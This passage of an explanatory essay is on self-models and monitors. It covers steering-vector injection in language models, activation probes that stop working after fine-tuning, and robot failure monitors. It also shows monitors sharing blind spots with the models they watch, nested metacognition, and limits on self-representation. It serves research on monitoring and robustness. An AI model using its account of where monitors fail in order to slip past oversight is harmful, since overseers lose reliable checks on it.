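The best direct evidence on self-correction comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, including Graziano, 2026). The team asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while boosting an unrelated feature in their activations throughout each answer. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation.

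Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 and identified explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery when the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, recovered in 3.8% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models each recovered in under 1%. With only five models from two families, the difference could come from design or training instead of size.

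The effect on robustness is small. A 3.8% recovery rate would raise the average score by only 3.8 points, even if every recovery raised the score from 0 to 100. But the measure misses models that drift back to the topic without saying so.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. They found 26 and switched them off:

| Llama-3.3-70B during the disturbance | Answers with a restart | Answers that recovered |
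|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| With the 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Told to stop and return to the topic if it strays | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce recovery, so these 26 features contribute to it. But most recoveries still happened with the 26 switched off, and about half of the 26 were more active when the answer was on topic, so they are not simply an error detector.

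A further control showed that reading its own text can be enough to make the model restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of off-topic answers to the same model without any disturbance. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the disturbed model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the undisturbed model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the disturbed model's. The disturbance seems to make corrections harder both to start and to complete.

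The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The disturbed model's text scored 54.5 for relevance after its own corrections, 30.4 when the researchers instead gave it an equally long on-topic passage to continue, and 8.7 with no passage. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction might be a better guide than the supplied passage. The comparison may also favour the model's own corrections, because the researchers took them from episodes in which it had recovered.

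After McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, the model restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They didn't disturb the model during training, and doing so might have taught it more.

### Detection without resistance

A model can become very good at detecting disturbances and still not resist them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts, then tested five of the models on factual questions while injecting a vector that pushed them towards a particular wrong answer.

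| Model | Injections detected after training | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before training | Gave the targeted wrong answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models gave the targeted wrong answer more often after learning to detect injections, but they didn't necessarily give fewer right answers. Under the strongest injection, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent, and so neither right nor the targeted wrong answer. The share of correct answers would be a better measure of robustness.

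The training also reduced Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. A control model trained for the same length of time on an unrelated task would help show whether learning to detect injections made the models easier to mislead, or whether any training of that length would have done so.

Rivera and Africa's explanation is that the model turns the disturbance into a signal that affects its report, but the part of the computation that produces the answer doesn't use that signal to counteract the disturbance.

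Another program could instead ask the model whether it detects an injection and, if it does, discard its original answer and run the model again or pass the question to a different one. The larger system might then be more robust even though the language model isn't. But this would protect the system only against disturbances that the model can detect. When Rivera and Africa built concept vectors by other methods, Gemma detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones in its training, and at most 9% of the rest.

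## What if the self-model is wrong?

A false self-model can do more harm than having none. Take the robot that measures its distance from a door with two sensors, whose error variances are 1 cm² and 9 cm². Suppose a technician plugs them in the wrong way round, so the robot mistakes the bad sensor for the good one. It gives the good sensor a weight of 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, so the variance of its estimate is

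0.1² × 1 + 0.9² × 9 = 7.3

| Self-model | Weight on the good sensor | Actual variance | Variance the robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| None (equal weights) | 0.5 | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Variances swapped | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

The swap also makes the robot overconfident, because it predicts a typical error of 0.95 cm when the real figure is 2.7 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range that should contain the true distance 95% of the time will do so only about half the time.

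The robot can't discover the swap from how much the two sensors disagree, because the variance of the difference between their readings is 1 + 9 = 10 whichever sensor is the good one. A third sensor would let the robot detect the swap. If the third sensor's variance is 4, the difference between its readings and the good sensor's will have a variance of 5, compared with 13 for the bad sensor.

*Kalman filters*, a standard way to track moving objects, have the same weakness because they weight each measurement by a stored estimate of its noise. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) notes that the filter is guaranteed to be optimal only if that estimate is correct and constant, among other conditions. In simulations for *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026), the filter's uncertainty ranges contained the true value 90% of the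 time when its noise model was right. Across all the levels of unexpected noise tested, the average was 64%, with results from 27% to 90%.

Smaller mistakes matter less when the sensors are very different. With variances of 1 and 9, any self-model that ranks the sensors correctly beats equal weights. But with variances of 1 and 2, equal weights give a combined estimate with a variance of 0.75, and the ideal weights only reduce that to 0.67. A robot whose self-model wrongly puts the better sensor's variance at one-ninth of the other's would get 0.83, which is worse than ignoring the difference.

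Economists have a similar finding, which they call the "forecast combination puzzle". Simple averages of several forecasts often do at least as well as averages with carefully estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that estimated weights can be further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the possible gain is often too small to make up for such errors. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the usual way of producing the combinations, which makes a real advantage hard to detect in tests, and recommend more efficient estimation. A designer should therefore check that a self-model beats equal weights, especially when the sensors are about equally good.

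### When perception changes

A self-model goes out of date when someone retrains the perception it describes, which is why Rabiee and Biswas retrain their introspection function after every update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much updates affect *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. The probes recognised four kinds of prompt, including harmful requests and text containing personal information. Like a self-model with internal access, they depend on the model's internal states, though their task wasn't to predict its mistakes.

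Duan trained the probes on two language models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in up to 12 ways. Storing the weights less precisely lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. The most stable probes distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming.

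Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes kept working after a model had learned to imitate a reasoning model. This result is compatible with Duan's, which it seems to contradict, if some kinds of information move less than others during training. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the same set of prompts that Duan used for the most stable kind.

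A stale probe is often easy to repair. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning usually preserved the information but changed how the activations represented it. Realigning the activations repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any labels. However, engineers need access to the activations and have to recheck each probe after fine-tuning, which requires labelled examples.

A self-model with access only to outputs can relearn its error rates, but a long record makes it slow to change. Suppose a robot has learned from 10,000 frames that its detector hallucinates 0.05 umbrellas per frame, and an update then raises the true rate to 0.5. If the robot gives every frame equal weight, it will need about 8,000 more frames before its estimate reaches 0.25. It could adapt much faster by using only the last 100 frames, but its estimate would then typically be off by about 0.02 when the true rate was steady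 at 0.05.

### When the environment changes

Fog can make a robot's detector worse and so make the robot's self-model wrong. Suppose the self-model contains a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, but fog has cut the hit rate to 0.5. The robot starts with even odds that there is an umbrella in the doorway, and the detector reports nothing in three independent frames. The robot will put the odds of an umbrella at about 1 to 340, when they should be about 1 to 3, because it treats the lack of a detection as much stronger evidence than it is.

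*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail at a task, using the internal features of the network controlling the arm. The data were 434 recorded runs of four such networks on real arms. A frozen monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it had learned, but only 0.536, close to guessing, after an unannounced switch of both the task and the controlling network. This result therefore combines the effects of a new environment and an out-of-date self-model.

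The remedy is to adjust the monitor's last layer after every attempt, according to whether the attempt succeeded, while pulling it towards its original settings. After a switch, this raised the AUROC to 0.656, but the monitor was still not very reliable. In simulations where the controlling network stayed the same but the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the gripper changed, the adjusted monitor beat the frozen one on four of five sets of tests, by 0.02 to 0.05, and made no clear difference on the fifth.

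Another method refitted the monitor to recent attempts whenever a statistical test detected a change. In the simulations, this method scored lower than the frozen monitor on all five sets, so an outdated self-model may still be worth keeping as a starting point.

Adjusting the monitor takes little computation, but someone or something has to judge correctly whether each attempt succeeded. A robot that stops whenever the monitor raises an alarm would also get fewer of these judgments, because it never learns whether the stopped attempts would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem because they ran their monitors only on recordings.

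### When perception and self-model share a blind spot

A self-model can also fail to recognise the errors it is supposed to catch. Suppose a detector is wrong 10% of the time and a monitor misses 10% of its errors. Then only 1% of the detector's reports are undetected errors. But suppose half of the errors involve mirrors, which neither network was trained on, and the monitor misses all of those. Undetected errors then make up more than 5% of reports. The designer won't notice this if the test pictures don't contain mirrors either.

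Using a model from another company as the monitor may not help much, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency to be stronger among more accurate models. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which used 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

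Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of quantities. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging their estimates would have made the bias about 3.9 times smaller, but it didn't shrink at all. These studies compared models' answers and didn't test whether the models could detect each other's errors, but a monitor that would make the same mistake has little basis for detecting it.

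A better remedy is to give the self-model a different kind of evidence, such as depth measurements or touch. This also helps when the shared problem is an assumption, such as MetaCOG's assumption that errors don't repeat from frame to frame. It requires extra hardware, though, which has blind spots of its own. A cheaper option is to have a person check a random sample of reports, including ones the monitor accepted. In the mirror example, the person would have to check nearly 20 accepted reports, on average, to find one undetected error.

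### Does the monitor need a monitor?

A monitor doesn't have to be free of errors to help. It is worth having whenever the robot does better with it than without it. If perception needs a monitor because it makes mistakes, the monitor seems to need one too, and so on without end. But the designer can judge each further monitor by the same test, and stop adding levels when the next one wouldn't help enough to justify adding it.

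Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, tested how many levels people can manage. Twelve experienced observers, including three of the researchers, completed 9,600 trials in total. They answered four kinds of question:

1. Which of two striped patterns has the wider stripes?
2. Is your confidence in that answer high or low?
3. Which of your last two confidence ratings better matched your performance?
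4. Is your confidence in that choice high or low?

People were right about the stripes 78% of the time, and their judgments were better than chance at all four levels. Compared with an ideal observer who had the same eyesight, they tended to do worse at higher levels. Even for the ideal observer, each level was less informative than the one below. Recht and colleagues calculated that it could take 8,000 trials to distinguish an ideal observer from a random one at a fifth level, but each person completed only 800. They conclude that judgments beyond the fourth level are unlikely to be useful in practice.

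This supports the claim that the number of useful levels is limited, but not the claim that the upper levels improve results. Nobody used the third and fourth answers to correct anything, and asking for them did not substantially change how well people judged their confidence at the second level.

People may also have answered the third question without examining their confidence in any new way. In a similar experiment, Sherman and Seth (*Knowing that you know that you know?*, 2024) asked 30 people to predict a grade from A to D for each of their judgments, then choose which of two predictions was more accurate. They chose correctly 68% of the time. They could have done so by choosing the more extreme grade, since people are usually surer when they predict an A or a D than when they predict a B or a C. When Sherman and Seth left out the extreme grades, the chosen trials scored no better on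 a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

They also reanalysed Recht and colleagues' data, using only pairs with equal confidence ratings. The advantage of the chosen trials on this measure was no longer significant, but it fell only from 0.05 to 0.04. The sample of 12 people is too small to tell whether the shortcut explains the result.

A third level, which judges how reliable a confidence rating is, may not need a separate monitor. Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, had 36 people rate their confidence in their answers as high or low and then say how certain they were of that rating. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best that a person's accuracy allows. The score was 0.96 when people were certain of their rating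 and 0.46 when they weren't. But a single four-point confidence scale, with the two extreme ratings counted as certain, gave almost the same scores, 0.98 and 0.45. The extra question added no measurable noise.

An engineer might therefore get the benefit of a third level by giving the first monitor a finer confidence scale. But a finer scale can't reveal a mistake in the confidence estimate itself. The robot with the swapped sensors would still report false precision. To find the mistake, it needs outside evidence, such as a third sensor or the results of its actions.

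### A theorem about self-representation

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that no physical system can have a complete model of itself. The proof assumes that the system and its environment are finite, that they exchange a limited number of bits across a boundary, and that each has its own state, which in quantum terms means they aren't entangled. It also assumes that a system can get meaningful information only with a measuring standard physically built into it, much as a person needs a ruler to measure length.

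The proof relies mainly on counting. Building a standard takes more bits than the standard can read, so it can't measure its own machinery or determine how it would respond to every input. One component also can't determine another's complete input-output function by observing it. For non-quantum systems, the result follows from Moore's older theorem that no finite series of tests can establish what function a black box computes.

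So a self-model can't determine from a detector's outputs how the detector would respond to every possible image. Adding monitors of monitors can't complete the model either. The theorem also implies that one component may detect a change in another's behaviour but be unable to determine what change in context caused it.

None of this rules out learning an error rate, because an error rate contains far less information than a complete input-output function. If a robot finds 30 false umbrella reports in 100 scenes, it has a useful estimate for similar scenes, even though many detectors could have produced the same number. Fields and colleagues say that systems can have models of themselves, but that these models can only be rough, have to be learned under supervision from the environment and can never be complete.

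They also make the stronger claim that systems can't, in general, test their self-models empirically. This follows if testing a model means proving it right for every input, but not if testing includes finding evidence against the model. If a robot's self-model predicts 5 false reports in 100 scenes and the robot finds 50, it has good reason to reject the model, provided it has some independent way to recognise false reports. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out partial self-models, but it is a reason not to rely on a system alone to judge its own self-model.

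### How to test a self-model

A designer should compare the self-model with a lesioned version whose contents are fixed at sensible values, such as error rates measured during development. For a self-model that reads internal features, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends changing a feature and checking that the robot's actions change as predicted. Changes of the same size to random features shouldn't have the same effect. The paper also recommends comparing the self-model with a monitor that uses only outside observations.

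The self-model also needs testing in a shifted environment, with no signal to the system that conditions have changed. The designer should change the environment and the perception software separately and then together, measuring how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover. The test should include a harmless change too. When Jadhav and colleagues recoloured the walls in their simulations, the robot's success rate hardly changed. If a monitor raises many more alarms after a change like that, it is probably detecting novelty rather than errors.

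Finally, the designer should give the system a false self-model, for example by swapping the error rates for umbrellas and chairs. If the two rates differ substantially and swapping them changes nothing, the system probably isn't using its self-model. If performance gets worse, the designer can see how much damage a false self-model does and whether the system corrects it. MetaCOG was tested this way by accident when its lesioned version, whose self-model had error rates that were far too high, did worse than Faster R-CNN alone. For the robot with two sensors, the designer could swap the sensors' variances in the self-model and time how long the error variance stays above 2.5, its level with no self-model.
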